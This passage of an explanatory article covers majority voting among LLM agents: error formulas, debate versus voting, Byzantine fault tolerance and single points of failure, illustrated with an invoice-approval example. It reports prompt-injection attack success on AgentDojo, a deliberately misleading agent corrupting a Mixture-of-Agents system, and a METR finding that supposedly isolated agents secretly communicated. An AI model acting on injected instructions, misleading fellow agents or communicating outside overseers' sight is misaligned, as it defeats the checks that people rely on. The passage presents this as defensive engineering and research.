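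To calculate how reliable a step becomes, suppose each vote goes to either the right answer, with probability *p*, or a single wrong answer, with probability 1 − *p*. With *k* = 2, the votes might arrive in the order right, wrong, right, right, which has probability *p*³(1 − *p*). Switching every vote gives wrong, right, wrong, wrong, which has probability *p*(1 − *p*)³ and makes the wrong answer win. The original sequence is (*p*/(1 − *p*))² times as likely as the switched one.

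Every order in which the right answer wins has such a reverse. The winner always has exactly *k* more votes than the loser, so the ratio is always (*p*/(1 − *p*))^*k*. One of the answers must eventually win, which gives

P(right answer wins) = 1 / (1 + ((1 − *p*)/*p*)^*k*).

The same formula applies to an ordinary majority vote won by a margin of *k*. MAKER continues voting until the margin reaches *k*, whereas an ordinary vote ends with whatever margin results.

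Each vote increases the right answer's lead by 2*p* − 1 on average, so a step takes about *k*/(2*p* − 1) votes. The table shows what is needed for a 90% chance of completing a million steps without error.

| Accuracy of one agent per step | Lead needed, *k* | Average votes per step | Agents needed in a vote of fixed size |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99.9% | 3 | 3.0 | 5 |
| 99% | 4 | 4.1 | 9 |
| 90% | 8 | 10 | 27 |

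At 60% accuracy, *k* would have to be 40 and each step would take about 200 votes. Longer tasks are much less of a problem than inaccurate agents. At 99% accuracy, increasing *k* by one is enough for a task 99 times as long.

Each agent's share of the task has to be small because the computation needed for voting grows exponentially with the number of steps each agent handles. An agent that gets each step right 99% of the time would complete 1,000 steps without an error only about once in 23,000 attempts, so a vote would almost never include two matching correct answers.

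### A million moves without an error

Meyerson and colleagues tested MAKER on the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle with three pegs and a stack of disks of different sizes. The player must move the stack to another peg, one disk at a time, without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, this takes 1,048,575 moves, according to *Shattering the Illusion* (2025), a post by Cognizant, whose laboratory led the work.

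The researchers used GPT-4.1-mini, a small model that made errors on 0.22% of a sample of steps. From this error rate, they calculated that *k* = 3 would give at least a 95% chance of completing the whole task without a mistake. MAKER then made every move correctly.

The projections in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* show how the choice of model affects the cost of such a run:

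| Model | Errors per step | Lead needed, *k* | Projected cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20B | 3.6% | 6 | $1,700 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0.22% | 3 | $3,500 |
| o3-mini | 0.18% | 3 | $9,400 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 18.4% | 12 | $71,200 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 100% | None is enough | – |

These are estimates from late-2025 prices, not the actual cost of the run. The cheapest option was a model that made errors 16 times as often as GPT-4.1-mini. Meyerson and colleagues still chose GPT-4.1-mini because the service running it was more reliable, which matters when a task needs over three million calls.

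### How far the result carries over

The Towers of Hanoi suits this method unusually well. Every prompt contained a procedure that determines the next move, each step had exactly one right answer, and a few lines of text described the whole state. A short program can also solve the puzzle without any language model.

Meyerson and colleagues reply that they wanted to test whether agents can carry out a known plan, separately from whether they can find one. They answer the objection that real tasks often tolerate a few errors by saying that a test with no tolerance exposes every kind of error that may occur in a long run. Cognizant likewise describes planning and generating ideas as the next step.

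They also tried a version in which agents propose ways to split a problem and vote on the proposals. As *k* rose, its accuracy reached 100% on multiplying five-digit numbers and 95% on six-digit ones. But multiplication has one right answer and well-known ways to divide the work, so this is weak evidence that voting would work for a task such as settling a dispute with a supplier, where agents can still fail by correctly carrying out every step of a wrong plan.

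The formula's assumption that accuracy is the same at every step is a harder problem. Before the full run, Meyerson and colleagues ran GPT-4.1-mini twice on the same 10,000 steps and found no step that it got wrong both times. This was a weak check because each run contained only about 22 errors. Even if one error in ten recurred, the check would find no repeated errors about 10% of the time.

Some errors recurred in the full run. If errors had been independent, the first two votes would both have been wrong on only one or two steps. They were both wrong on many more steps when long answers counted and a program repaired badly formatted ones. Discarding the long and badly formatted answers removed some of the shared errors, but not all.

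One step needed 18 votes. The prompt listed the disks on each peg from bottom to top, and in some answers the model misread which disk was on top and moved disk 13 onto disk 2, which is illegal. Two of the published wrong answers made this move but gave different resulting states. MAKER compares the move and the state together, so it counted them as different answers, which split the votes for the illegal move. A simple program could have rejected the move, but the experiment used no such check.

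A few hard steps can ruin a long task without noticeably changing the average accuracy. Suppose agents are right 60% of the time on ten steps in a million and 99% of the time on the rest. With *k* = 4, the chance of getting every step right is 16%, compared with 99% if the ten hard steps were like the others. On a step where agents are right only 40% of the time and otherwise all give the same wrong answer, increasing *k* from 4 to 8 lowers the chance that the right answer wins from 16% to 4%.

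Meyerson and colleagues suggest rewording the prompt between votes or using different models. Either may help if the mistake depends on the wording or the model, but not if every agent lacks the same information.

### Where the errors are in real tasks

Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues argue in *Beyond Exponential Decay* (2025) that the usual compounding formula is too pessimistic because errors are concentrated at a few key points. In the studies they cite, only about 5% to 10% of tokens (the pieces of words that a language model produces one at a time) depend on distant context or strongly affect the result. They expect the rest to become almost error-free as context accumulates.

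For an agent, success would then depend on the number of key decisions. If a task has ten such decisions, each right 95% of the time, and the agent never errs on the rest, it succeeds about 60% of the time whether the task has 100 steps or 1,000. But this holds only if key decisions make up a smaller share of the steps as tasks get longer. If their share stays fixed, success still falls exponentially. Arbuzov and colleagues describe their argument as a synthesis of other research, and they leave the link between tokens and agents' steps to future work.

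In *Agentic Test-Time Scaling for WebAgents*, Lee, Erdogan and colleagues (2026) tested voting at every step of web browser tasks. Each time, a model proposed several actions, another model call grouped equivalent ones, and the agent performed the one with the most votes.

| Proposals per step | Success on WebArena-Lite | Success on Online-Mind2Web |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 38.8% | 22.6% |
| 5 | 42.4% | 20.2% |
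| 10 | 43.2% | 17.9% |
| 20 | 43.0% | 15.1% |

Tasks on WebArena-Lite take about ten steps. If the failures had come from independent slips spread evenly over those steps, a success rate of 38.8% would imply 91% accuracy per step, and five votes at each step would have raised success to about 94%. Voting actually raised it only to 42.4%, so most failures probably had causes that repeated samples from one model share.

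On Online-Mind2Web, more votes made the agent perform worse. Lee and colleagues suspect that equivalent actions still counted as different ones and split the vote. The size of the decline is less certain than the lack of any benefit, because each setting was run only once and a language model judged the results.

The votes were most divided at a few pivotal steps, particularly in runs that failed. Lee and colleagues therefore used a separate model call to choose between the proposed actions. This helped when the vote was divided but tended to hurt when it overruled a near-unanimous vote. Using the extra call only for divided votes raised success to 47.9% on WebArena-Lite and 32.0% on Online-Mind2Web. Those figures use the best of several thresholds for what counts as divided. The average over all thresholds on WebArena-Lite was 45.6%, which was better than a plain vote.

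For the supplier's account, this suggests a cheap first vote on every entry and more effort where the agents disagree.

### The Six Sigma Agent's error rate

*The Six Sigma Agent*, by researchers at the software company Lyzr, describes a similar system for business tasks. The system splits a task into small actions, has five agents perform each one, and groups their answers by meaning. If no group contains at least 60% of the answers, it adds agents, up to a total of 13. The paper's main result is 3.4 errors per million actions, the manufacturing standard known as Six Sigma, compared with 50,000 for a single agent.

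According to an appendix, the error rates are calculated from the majority formula rather than counted in real work. The calculation assumes that each agent errs 5% of the time, independently of the others. For 13 agents, the formula gives about 1.0 error per million, which is below the target of 3.4.

The system also rarely uses 13 agents. Three matching answers out of five make up 60%, which is enough under the stated rule, so the system accepts a wrong answer if at least three of the first five agents give it. With two possible answers, that happens about 1,160 times per million even if errors are independent. If the system instead added agents after every three-to-two split, it would still accept about 30 wrong answers per million, because sometimes four or five of the first five agents make the same mistake.

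Correlation matters even more. The paper reports an error correlation of 0.08 between models from different families, far below the 0.39 that Kohli measured among nine models. It also gives a formula for correlated errors, which treats the agents as sharing a single outcome in a fraction *r* of cases and as independent in the rest:

error rate = (1 − *r*) × (error rate of an independent vote) + *r* × (error rate of one agent).

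With *r* = 0.08 and a 5% error rate, the last term alone is 0.4%, or 4,000 errors per million. Meeting the target with 13 agents would require a correlation of at most about 0.00005. The paper puts the tolerable correlation at 0.99 because its calculation solves for 1 − *r* instead of *r*.

The paper also gets the task length wrong. At 3.4 errors per million actions, a 99.99% chance of completing a task without error allows about 29 actions, not the 29,400 that the paper states.

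Voting could still be very useful. At 4,000 errors per million actions, a 100-action task would succeed 67% of the time, compared with 0.6% for a single agent that errs on 5% of actions. But a company that relied on the published figure would expect almost no failures.

### Voting before acting

Voting at each step requires answers that the aggregator can compare. If the next step is to write to a supplier about missing chairs, five agents will produce five different letters. They can instead vote on whether to request a credit note or a new delivery, and one agent can then write the letter.

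*Disagree to Explore, Agree to Commit* (2026) applies a similar idea to programming agents. At each step, the system samples 16 proposals and compares only their commands, not the reasoning behind them. It favours variety while the agent is exploring, then favours agreement once at least two proposals would make a change.

Votes also become unreliable if the data changes while the agents are working. If a payment arrives while five agents are looking up a supplier's balance, they may report different amounts, each correct when the agent checked. Giving every agent the same saved copy of the records solves this, but the original records may still change before the system acts on the vote.

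Irreversible actions are the greatest danger. If each of the five invoice agents can make payments, the supplier may receive five payments before the aggregator counts any votes. The agents must therefore vote on a proposed action, and only one component should then carry it out.

Balakrishnan, Bharambe and colleagues (2026), in *LogAct*, describe a system that works this way:

1. An agent writes the action it intends to take in a permanent log.
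2. Voters, which can be language models or ordinary programs, read the proposal and record their votes.
3. A separate component counts the votes and records whether to proceed.
4. An executor carries out approved actions and records the results.

The executor runs separately from the voters and has no permission to write votes. Otherwise, one harmful command that passed the vote could change the voters and cause every later command to be approved.

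Balakrishnan and colleagues point out that voters cannot approve a withdrawal just because the account holds enough money when they check it. Another program may spend the money before the executor acts. The voters should instead approve a command that includes a condition, such as "pay this invoice only if it is still unpaid". The payment system must check the condition and make the payment as one indivisible operation.

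*Epistemic-Probabilistic Model for Guarded Multi-Agent LLM Coordination* (2026) similarly requires the system to check and record an action against the same version of the state, or to check it again if the state has changed. A person's approval does not replace this check, so if a manager approves a payment days after the vote and the state has changed, the system must still check the payment again.

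The executor can also crash after the bank has accepted a payment but before recording the result. If it tries again, it may pay twice. In LogAct, the restarted executor reports the interruption instead of repeating the command. The agent then proposes ways to find out what happened, and the voters must approve those too. If the bank ignores repeated requests with the same payment reference, the executor can safely retry.

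Balakrishnan and colleagues tested the voters on AgentDojo, a benchmark with hidden instructions meant to make an agent take unwanted actions. With a model from 2024, 48.2% of the attacks succeeded. A voter that applied fixed rules reduced this to 1.4% but also blocked legitimate work. Adding a language model that could overrule that voter restored most of the work, leaving a loss of about 3%, but tasks took 82% longer than with no voters. With a newer model, no attacks succeeded even without voters, so the test mainly shows how voting can protect a weaker agent.

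## Letting agents talk before they vote, and coping with agents that mislead

In many systems, the agents read one another's answers and reasons before they vote. Researchers call this multi-agent debate. Discussion can spread both correct arguments and mistakes. If one invoice agent points out that the delivery record shows 38 chairs, the four that overlooked this can check the record and change their votes to "hold". But if one agent mistakenly writes that the missing chairs arrived later, the others may believe it, and all five votes then rest on the same mistake.

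Discussion can make a vote less accurate without making any agent less accurate. If five independent agents are each right 90% of the time, their majority is right 99.1% of the time. If they first talk until they all adopt the opinion of one agent chosen at random, each agent is still right 90% of the time, but the accuracy of the vote falls to 90%. For these agents, a discussion that always ends in agreement improves the vote only if the agreed answer is right more than 99.1% of the time.

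### Debate compared with an immediate vote

Choi, Zhu and Li (2025), in *Debate or Vote*, compared the two approaches on seven sets of questions on subjects such as arithmetic, medicine and everyday knowledge. Five copies of one model answered each question, and the researchers counted these first answers as a vote. They then let the agents debate for two, three or five rounds and counted again. Depending on the version of the debate, each agent read all the other answers, each read only some of them, or a central agent combined the answers after each round.

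| Average accuracy on seven sets | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| One agent | 72.1% | 62.0% |
| Five agents, immediate vote | 76.9% | 72.4% |
| Five agents, best form of debate | 73.8% | 69.9% |
| Five agents, five rounds of reading all answers | 70.5% | 67.6% |

With Qwen, the immediate vote beat debate only because of the arithmetic questions, where the vote was right 99% of the time and the form of debate that did best overall was right 76% of the time. Without those questions, both were right about 73% of the time. With Llama, the vote still leads by about two points without them. Debate did slightly better on some question sets, including the medical questions with Qwen, and with a larger Qwen model the two methods scored almost the same on the two sets tried. The results are therefore stronger evidence that debate adds little to a vote than that it does harm. But two rounds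 of debate require 15 answers, while an immediate vote requires five.

Choi and colleagues explain the result with a model in which an agent's belief works like an urn of coloured balls. Suppose the urn holds three "hold" balls and one "pay" ball, so the agent answers "hold" 75% of the time. The agent then reads four other agents' answers and adds a matching ball for each. If those agents also answer "hold" 75% of the time, it adds an average of three "hold" balls and one "pay" ball, so the share of "hold" balls stays at 75% on average.

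In general, let the urn start with *n* balls, of which a share *p* stands for the right answer. If the agent reads *m* answers, each right with average probability *q*, the expected share after the discussion is

(*np* + *mq*) / (*n* + *m*).

This equals *p* whenever *q* = *p*. A quantity like this, whose expected next value is its present value, is called a martingale. A round of debate among equally good agents may push any one of them towards the right or the wrong answer, but it doesn't change their expected accuracy. Choi and colleagues found that their agents' average accuracy stayed almost flat from round to round.

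Discussion can still make the vote worse, because it makes the agents' answers more alike. On GSM8K, a vote among Qwen agents before any discussion was right 94.0% of the time. After three rounds in which every agent read every answer, the vote's accuracy fell to 85.3%, slightly below a single agent's 87.1%.

The formula also shows that an agent becomes more accurate after reading the answers of better agents and less accurate after reading those of worse ones. However, the proof is limited because it assumes that agents only count answers, whereas debate is supposed to help by letting them judge the arguments. An agent that recognises good arguments would give right answers more weight than wrong ones and so become more accurate. The flat results suggest that these small models were poor at recognising good arguments, but stronger models may be better.

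Choi and colleagues also tried having each agent keep its answer if it matched the majority answer from the previous round. When agents read all answers for two rounds, this rule raised Qwen's average from 73.3% to 76.3%, still slightly below the average from voting immediately.

### Voting compared with talking until the agents agree

A group can also skip the vote and talk until enough of its members agree. *Voting or Consensus?* (Kaesberg, Becker and colleagues, 2025) compared four voting rules with three consensus rules in groups of three agents. Under the voting rules, the agents discussed the question for three rounds and then voted on the proposed answers. Under the consensus rules, each agent said whether it agreed with the previous message, and the discussion ended once more than half, more than two-thirds or all of them agreed, depending on the rule.

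With Llama 3 8B, voting did better on reasoning tasks by 13.2 percentage points on average, and consensus did better on knowledge tasks by 2.8 points. The results for each task, and for the larger Llama 3 70B, make this pattern less convincing:

| Lead of voting over consensus, in points | Llama 3 8B | Llama 3 70B |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning: SQuAD 2.0, reading comprehension | +13.1 | +13.5 |
| Reasoning: StrategyQA, questions needing several steps | +0.2 | +1.0 |
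| Reasoning: MuSR, murder mysteries | +26.4 | −1.3 |
| Knowledge: MMLU | −2.3 | +1.1 |
| Knowledge: MMLU-Pro | −4.9 | −2.6 |
| Knowledge: GPQA | −1.3 | −0.6 |

Two-thirds of the 13.2 points come from the murder mysteries, where the small model often failed to follow the instructions when it worked by consensus. The larger model did not have this problem, and the lead disappeared. With the larger model, voting gained an average of 4.4 points on reasoning, and consensus gained 0.7 on knowledge. On four of the six tasks, a single 70B agent that reasoned step by step beat the average of both kinds of group. The voting groups also talked for an average of 3.4 rounds, compared with 1.4 for the consensus groups, so the decision rule was not the only difference between them.

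The tests of how agents should prepare for a vote are more useful to system builders. In the usual set-up, one agent proposed an answer and the others mostly polished it. When every agent wrote its own answer first, accuracy on StrategyQA rose by 3.3 points on average. It rose by 7.4 points when the agents also stopped exchanging messages and saw only the answers from the previous round. More rounds of talk before the vote slightly lowered accuracy, while more agents slightly raised it.

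Kaesberg and colleagues also found that agents tend not to object. When agents could approve any number of answers, they often approved all of them, and 59% of the discussions on MMLU ended without a decision. Agents that reviewed a finished answer challenged it less often if they could read the discussion behind it. A reviewing agent should therefore see the task and the answer, but not the discussion.

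### Ten copies of one model

Part of the benefit of debate may come from giving each agent a second chance to answer. To separate this effect from that of discussion, Bertalanič and Fortuna (2026), in *The Cost of Consensus*, had ten copies of a small model answer a question, revise their answers twice and then vote. In one condition, each agent read the other nine agents' answers and reasons before revising. In another, each agent saw only its own previous answer.

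| Accuracy of the vote | Each agent revises alone | Agents debate |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, mathematics | 61.0% | 58.8% |
| Ministral-3-8B, mathematics | 48.3% | 20.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, mathematics | 41.0% | 39.3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, exam questions | 66.7% | 60.7% |
| Ministral-3-8B, exam questions | 65.3% | 62.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, exam questions | 47.7% | 45.0% |

Debate did worse in all six comparisons, although chance could explain the differences for Llama. It also used 2 to 3.5 times as many tokens, mainly because every agent had to read what nine others wrote. In a third condition, the agents read reasoning about unrelated problems. Qwen scored 63.2% on mathematics in this condition, higher than with debate, so reading about the actual problem seems to have added nothing useful.

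With Qwen and Llama, debate made the agents agree more but did not make their votes more accurate. On the exam questions, an average of 81.7% of Qwen agents backed the leading answer when they revised alone, and 90.1% did after debate. A large majority after a discussion is therefore weaker evidence than the same majority among agents that have not talked. If a company pays an invoice only when four of five agents agree, it should apply that rule to their first votes.

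Limiting contact between agents did little to prevent conformity. On mathematics, Qwen agents that read responses from only two other agents adopted the leading answer 69.4% of the time, compared with 73.4% when they read responses from nine.

The experiment was somewhat unfair to debate because the software shortened each agent's reasoning to about 140 tokens before passing it on, which may have cut off good arguments. Agents also had only 350 tokens for each mathematics answer, which may partly explain Ministral's collapse on those problems. After reading other agents' responses, its agents abandoned a right answer 70% of the time in mathematics, compared with 14.8% on the exam questions, where the limit was 1,024 tokens.

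### Where discussion can still help

The company can test discussion on its graded invoices by recording the agents' votes before and after they talk, and keep it only if the later vote is better. It can also limit discussion to invoices on which the first vote was close. If the agents' errors are independent, three-to-two votes are rare but produce most of the wrong decisions, so this limit saves money and avoids reopening decisions that had a clear majority.

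The most useful thing for agents to share is evidence that the others can check. For example, an agent can quote the line in the delivery record that shows 38 chairs, and a program can confirm that the line is there. Hiding the agents' conclusions is not enough. When Kaesberg and colleagues let agents exchange their reasoning but not their answers, accuracy on StrategyQA fell by 6.4 points.

If agents are meant to vote independently, the company has to verify that they cannot talk to one another. METR (August 2026), an independent evaluator of AI models, found in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that supposedly isolated agents had communicated with one another. One simple check is to put a different made-up reference number in each agent's copy of a test invoice, then search each agent's output and logs for numbers given only to the others.

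### How many agents it takes to survive *f* failures

With a reliable aggregator, a group needs *f* + 1 agents to tolerate *f* failures if failed agents only stop answering, because every answer that arrives is right. If failed agents give wrong answers, the group needs 2*f* + 1, because the right answers have to outnumber the wrong ones.

Without a reliable aggregator, the agents have to exchange votes and count them themselves. A Byzantine agent can then make honest agents count different totals, so the number of agents needed to tolerate *f* Byzantine agents rises to 3*f* + 1 if messages are unsigned.

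Lamport and colleagues begin their argument with three participants. Agent A tells B and C what to do with an invoice, and B and C compare notes. B has received "hold" from A, but C reports that A told it "pay". There are two possible explanations:

- C is faulty, and A told both of them "hold". B must then hold the invoice, because honest agents have to follow an honest A.
- A is faulty, and told B "hold" and C "pay".

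B receives the same messages in both cases, so it has to hold the invoice in both. By the same reasoning, C has to do whatever A tells it. If A is faulty, B holds the invoice while C pays it. Three agents therefore cannot cope with one Byzantine agent.

Larger groups reduce to this case. If six agents could cope with two Byzantine ones, each of three agents could simulate two of the six. The three could then cope with one Byzantine agent, which is impossible. The same argument shows that 3*f* agents cannot cope with *f* Byzantine ones.

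A fourth agent solves the problem for *f* = 1. A sends its vote to B, C and D, each of them passes on what it received to the other two, and each takes the majority of its three reports. If D is faulty, B and C still have two true reports each. If A is faulty, then B, C and D are honest, so they all get the same three reports and reach the same decision. The agents share every vote this way and then count identical lists.

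This protection requires many messages. Lamport and colleagues' procedure uses 156 messages to share a single vote among seven agents when up to two of them may be Byzantine, and 1,092 to share all seven votes. With a reliable aggregator, seven messages are enough.

Signatures make agreement much easier. If nobody can forge or alter a signed message, honest agents can agree on what an agent sent no matter how many others are faulty, because two conflicting votes signed by the same agent prove that it is faulty. The software that runs each agent should do the signing, not the language model. Agents can still agree on a list of votes that are wrong, so the group needs 2*f* + 1 agents to guarantee a correct majority when *f* of them are faulty.

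### Letting ordinary code count the votes

The theorems assume that honest participants follow the procedure exactly, which language models may not do. *Can AI Agents Agree?* (Berdoz, Rugli and Wattenhofer, 2026) tests this with a simple game. Each agent starts with a number between 0 and 50. In every round, the agents propose numbers, give reasons and vote on whether to stop. The game ends when two-thirds of them vote to stop, or after 50 rounds. The agreement is valid if all the honest agents hold the same number and one of them started with it. No agent has a reason to prefer one number to another.

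Only 41.6% of the 600 runs without a faulty agent ended in valid agreement. The larger of the two models, Qwen3-14B, succeeded in 67.4% of its runs and Qwen3-8B in 15.8%. Groups of four succeeded in 46.6% of runs and groups of 16 in 33.3%. Warning the agents that some of them might be malicious, when none were, lowered the larger model's success rate from 75.4% to 59.1%.

Berdoz and colleagues then added one to four faulty agents to a group of eight honest ones. The group reached valid agreement less often, mostly because it ran out of time. The honest agents seldom settled on an invalid number. In the invoice system, this would mean many invoices left undecided rather than many wrong payments.

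The test used small models from one family, with 25 runs per setting and only one strategy for the faulty agents. Stronger models would probably agree more often. But the test was easier than the Byzantine generals problem, because a faulty agent had to send the same message to everyone.

A few lines of code would solve the version without faulty agents in one round by collecting the numbers and choosing the lowest, so there is no reason to leave such a step to language models. Each agent should submit a vote in a fixed format, and an ordinary program should check who sent it, enforce the deadline, count the votes and apply the tie-breaking rule.

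Sometimes the parties can't agree on a single aggregator, for example when a buyer and a supplier each run their own agents. In that case, each side can run an established agreement protocol, such as Practical Byzantine Fault Tolerance (1999), and let the agents decide only how to vote.

### One misleading agent in a mixture of models

When a program counts votes, a misleading agent that cannot influence the others can change only one vote. Its effect has no such limit when a language model reads all the answers and writes the final one. *This Is Your Doge, If It Please You* (Wolf, Yoon and Bogunovic, 2025) measured a misleading agent's effect in a Mixture-of-Agents system, where models rewrite one another's answers. Three agents answered a question, three more wrote improved answers, and a seventh wrote the final one.

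This system had a length-adjusted win rate of 49.2% on AlpacaEval 2.0, with Llama 3.1 70B writing the final answers. When the researchers instructed one of the other six agents to mislead, the win rate fell to 37.9%, which cancelled the gains from using several models.

The damage was greater on questions about a long text, each with four possible answers. The researchers divided the text among the agents, and the final writer did not see it. The system was right 92.8% of the time with honest agents but only 44.3% with one misleading agent, not far above the 37.9% that the final writer achieved without help.

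This is close to a worst case, because the final writer had no way to check what it read. In the invoice system, the model that writes the final report should have the delivery record and the purchase order as well as the agents' accounts of them. Wolf and colleagues found that larger final writers were harder to mislead, though none was immune. They also tested defences that need no graded examples, inspired in part by the election of the doge of Venice, which alternated votes with drawing lots. These defences recovered most of the lost performance.

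### Weighting answers by confidence

*Rethinking the Reliability of Multi-agent System* (Zheng, Chen and colleagues, 2025) proposes giving confident agents more influence. Each agent attaches a confidence between 0 and 1 to its answer and adopts a neighbour's answer if the neighbour is more confident. The system then chooses the answer whose supporters have the highest average confidence, using the number of supporters only to break ties.

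The researchers measured confidence either by asking the agent to state it or by training a small classifier to estimate from the model's internal activations whether the agent's answer was right. The classifier correctly judged 84% to 95% of test answers, but it needs graded examples and access to the model's internals, which companies that rent a model usually lack.

In the main test, six of seven agents were faulty. When the group used the classifier, it still answered every mathematics and safety assessment question correctly, however the agents were connected. When it used stated confidence and every agent was connected to every other, it answered 90% of the mathematics questions correctly but only 30% of the safety questions.

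Zheng and colleagues present this as exceeding the classical limit of fewer than one-third faulty agents, but that limit applies to guarantees against any possible behaviour. Success against one kind of behaviour does not contradict it. The "malicious" agents were weaker models that tried to answer correctly. In the mathematics test with stated confidence, 70% of all first answers were right, so at least 65% of the "malicious" agents' answers must have been right.

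Each task also had only ten questions, which the researchers picked because the strong model tended to get them right and the weak one wrong. Even if the questions had been a random sample, ten right answers out of ten would be compatible with a true accuracy of 69%.

The rule for choosing the winner is risky because one overconfident agent, whether dishonest or just badly calibrated, can overturn a large majority. If four invoice agents answer "hold" with a confidence of 0.90 and one answers "pay" with 0.95, the system pays.

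### Letting each agent judge what it receives

*Robust Multi-Agent LLMs under Byzantine Faults* presents a method, Self-Anchored Consensus, that ignores what agents claim about their own reliability. Each agent first answers the question and scores its own answer between 0 and 1. The agents then repeat four steps:

1. Each agent sends its answer to its neighbours.
2. It scores every answer it receives, using its own model.
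3. It looks at the answers that score lower than its own and discards up to *F* of them, starting with the lowest. *F* is the number of faulty neighbours it has to tolerate.
4. It revises its answer in the light of the ones that remain.

Suppose an agent scores its own answer 0.8 and three other answers 0.9, 0.7 and 0.3. If *F* is 1, it discards the answer scored 0.3 and considers the ones scored 0.9 and 0.7.

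The method also requires the communication network to be (*F* + 1)-robust, meaning that for any two separate groups of agents, at least one group has a member with *F* + 1 or more neighbours outside that group. This is needed because discarding messages has the same effect as cutting connections, and too many cuts could split the agents into groups that never hear from each other.

If all seven agents in a network are connected to one another, the condition holds for *F* up to 3. When they are split into groups of three and four, each agent in the group of three has four neighbours outside it, which is *F* + 1 for *F* = 3. Two teams of three that share a single connection fail the condition even for *F* = 1, because no agent has more than one neighbour on the other team.

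When the network meets the condition and no agent has more than *F* faulty neighbours, every answer an agent keeps scores at least as high as the lowest score it gave to any reliable agent. This does not guarantee that the kept answers are correct, because a confidently wrong agent may give correct answers low scores and discard them.

The main tests used seven agents, connected in two or three ways. Four were strong models, two were weaker ones, and one was adversarial and always claimed full confidence, except in the HMMT-25 test, which had four strong agents and three adversarial ones. The table shows how often the majority of the seven was right after six rounds when every agent was connected to every other.

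| Questions | Confidence weighting | Self-Anchored Consensus | One strong agent before discussion |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH, 100 problems | 43.0% | 80.0% | 81% |
| MATH-500 | 47.2% | 74.4% | 68% |
| Commonsense, 30 questions | 16.7% | 83.3% | 83% |
| AIME 2025, competition mathematics | 0% | 76.7% | 74% |
| HMMT-25, competition mathematics | 10.0% | 93.3% | 100% |

Confidence weighting collapsed because it relied on the adversarial agent's claims. Self-Anchored Consensus prevented this, but in most tests the final majority was only about as accurate as one strong agent working alone.

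On HMMT-25, an immediate vote would have been right 100% of the time, but discussion lowered this to 93.3%. The strong agents, which used GPT-5.6-sol, held a majority of four out of seven and were right on every problem before they talked.

With seven agents and six rounds, Self-Anchored Consensus also requires 91 model calls per question, compared with seven for an immediate vote. The tests covered only one kind of adversarial behaviour, and only questions that an agent could answer in a single turn without tools. The method is mainly worth considering when the agents have no reliable aggregator to send their votes to.

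## Finding the parts whose failure no vote can repair

Agents that vote without influencing one another still depend on the system around them. Suppose that an orchestrator, an agent that hands out the work, finds the delivery record for each invoice and sends it to all five invoice agents. It picks the right record 95% of the time, and the agents then reach a correct majority 99.1% of the time. When it picks the wrong one, such as the record of an earlier delivery in which all 40 chairs arrived, every agent answers "pay". The whole system is therefore right

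0.95 × 0.9914 = 94.2%

of the time. Extra voters can only raise the second factor towards 1, so the result can never exceed 95%. With seven agents it is 94.7%. Keeping five agents and improving the orchestrator from 95% to 99% gives 98.2%, which no number of extra voters could achieve.

Engineers call such parts "in series" because every answer has to pass through all of them. If they fail independently, the system's reliability is the product of their reliabilities and that of the vote. Four shared parts that each work 99% of the time, followed by the same five-agent vote, give a reliability of 95.2%. If the failures are related, the product is no longer exact, but the system still cannot be more reliable than its least reliable shared part.

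The 95% limit applies only if a failed part always leads to a wrong result. A wrong delivery record sometimes leads to the right decision by luck, for example if chairs were missing from that delivery too. If this happened with one wrong record in five, the limit would rise to 96%. The agents may also notice that the order numbers don't match. Their instructions should let them report a wrong document instead of making them choose between "pay" and "hold".

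### Tracing an answer back to its sources

To find the shared parts, the company can take one finished decision and trace each of the five votes back to the original input, listing everything each agent read, used or ran on. A part that appears on all five lists is a single point of failure, meaning its failure alone can make the whole system fail. The aggregator is also a single point of failure, although it comes after the votes.

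| Shared part | Example of a failure that affects the whole vote |
|---|---|
| Input | A clerk typed 40 chairs instead of 38 |
| Instructions | The prompt doesn't mention credit notes |
| Orchestrator | It attaches the record of a different delivery |
| Memory | A saved note contains the false rule that this supplier always sends missing goods later |
| Tools | The database search leaves out the newest deliveries |
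| Model | Every copy overlooks split deliveries |
| Provider | The company's account expires and all calls fail |
| Data centre | A power failure stops two providers that rent machines in the same building |
| Aggregator | It counts a late vote on the previous invoice |

Parts with different names may depend on the same thing. For example, two search tools may query the same database, and two services may resell the same model. The company has to trace each part's dependencies until it reaches different machines, records or people. It should use logs of real runs as well as the design documents, because agents often choose their own tools.

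A part can be dangerous even if only some of the agents use it. If three of the five agents use the same search tool, one wrong search result can produce three wrong votes and decide the outcome. A majority vote can survive the failure of any one search tool only if no more than two agents depend on each tool, so five agents need at least three separate tools. Few companies will want three versions of every part, so they should start by adding alternatives for the parts that fail most often.

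### Misspelled questions put to 25 agents

In *More Agents Improve Math Problem Solving but Adversarial Robustness Gap Persists*, Alavi, Yeltay and colleagues (2025) tested what voting can do about faulty questions. They took majority votes among up to 25 copies of the same model, and did this for six open models and four sets of mathematics questions. Some questions were clean, some had stray punctuation marks, and others had spelling mistakes, including real ones from Wikipedia's edit history.

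Averaged over all models, question sets and types of noise, accuracy rose from 65.8% with one copy to 77.4% with 25. Most of the gain came from the first five copies. Voting also repaired much of the damage from punctuation. With five copies, light punctuation noise made almost no difference for most models. But the Wikipedia misspellings lowered accuracy by about 8% at every group size. Even with 25 copies, they typically made the group miss more than a tenth of the questions it got right without noise.

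In one question, a woman has 16 eggs a day, eats three, uses four for baking and sells the rest for $2 each, so she earns $18 a day. In the misspelled version, she "bakes muffins por heir friends every days Width four". One model treated the baking as irrelevant and answered $26.

A vote can remove random slips because they differ from copy to copy, but a misspelling that changes how the model reads the question tends to push all the copies towards the same mistake. Alavi and colleagues suggest that this is why the gap remains. Some questions may have been so garbled that their meaning was unclear. The models were small, with 4 to 14 billion parameters, and larger ones would probably understand more of the misspelled questions. The study did not test a mixed group of models, which might also do better than copies of one model.

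However, no model can recover a number that a scanner has misread. The company could give some agents the scanned delivery note and others the warehouse's own count, so that a mistake in one source shows up as a disagreement between the agents.

### What a central agent protects against

In many systems, one central agent hands out tasks, reads the results and decides what to do next. Experimental results seem to conflict on whether a central agent makes a system safer, mainly because researchers placed the fault in different positions.

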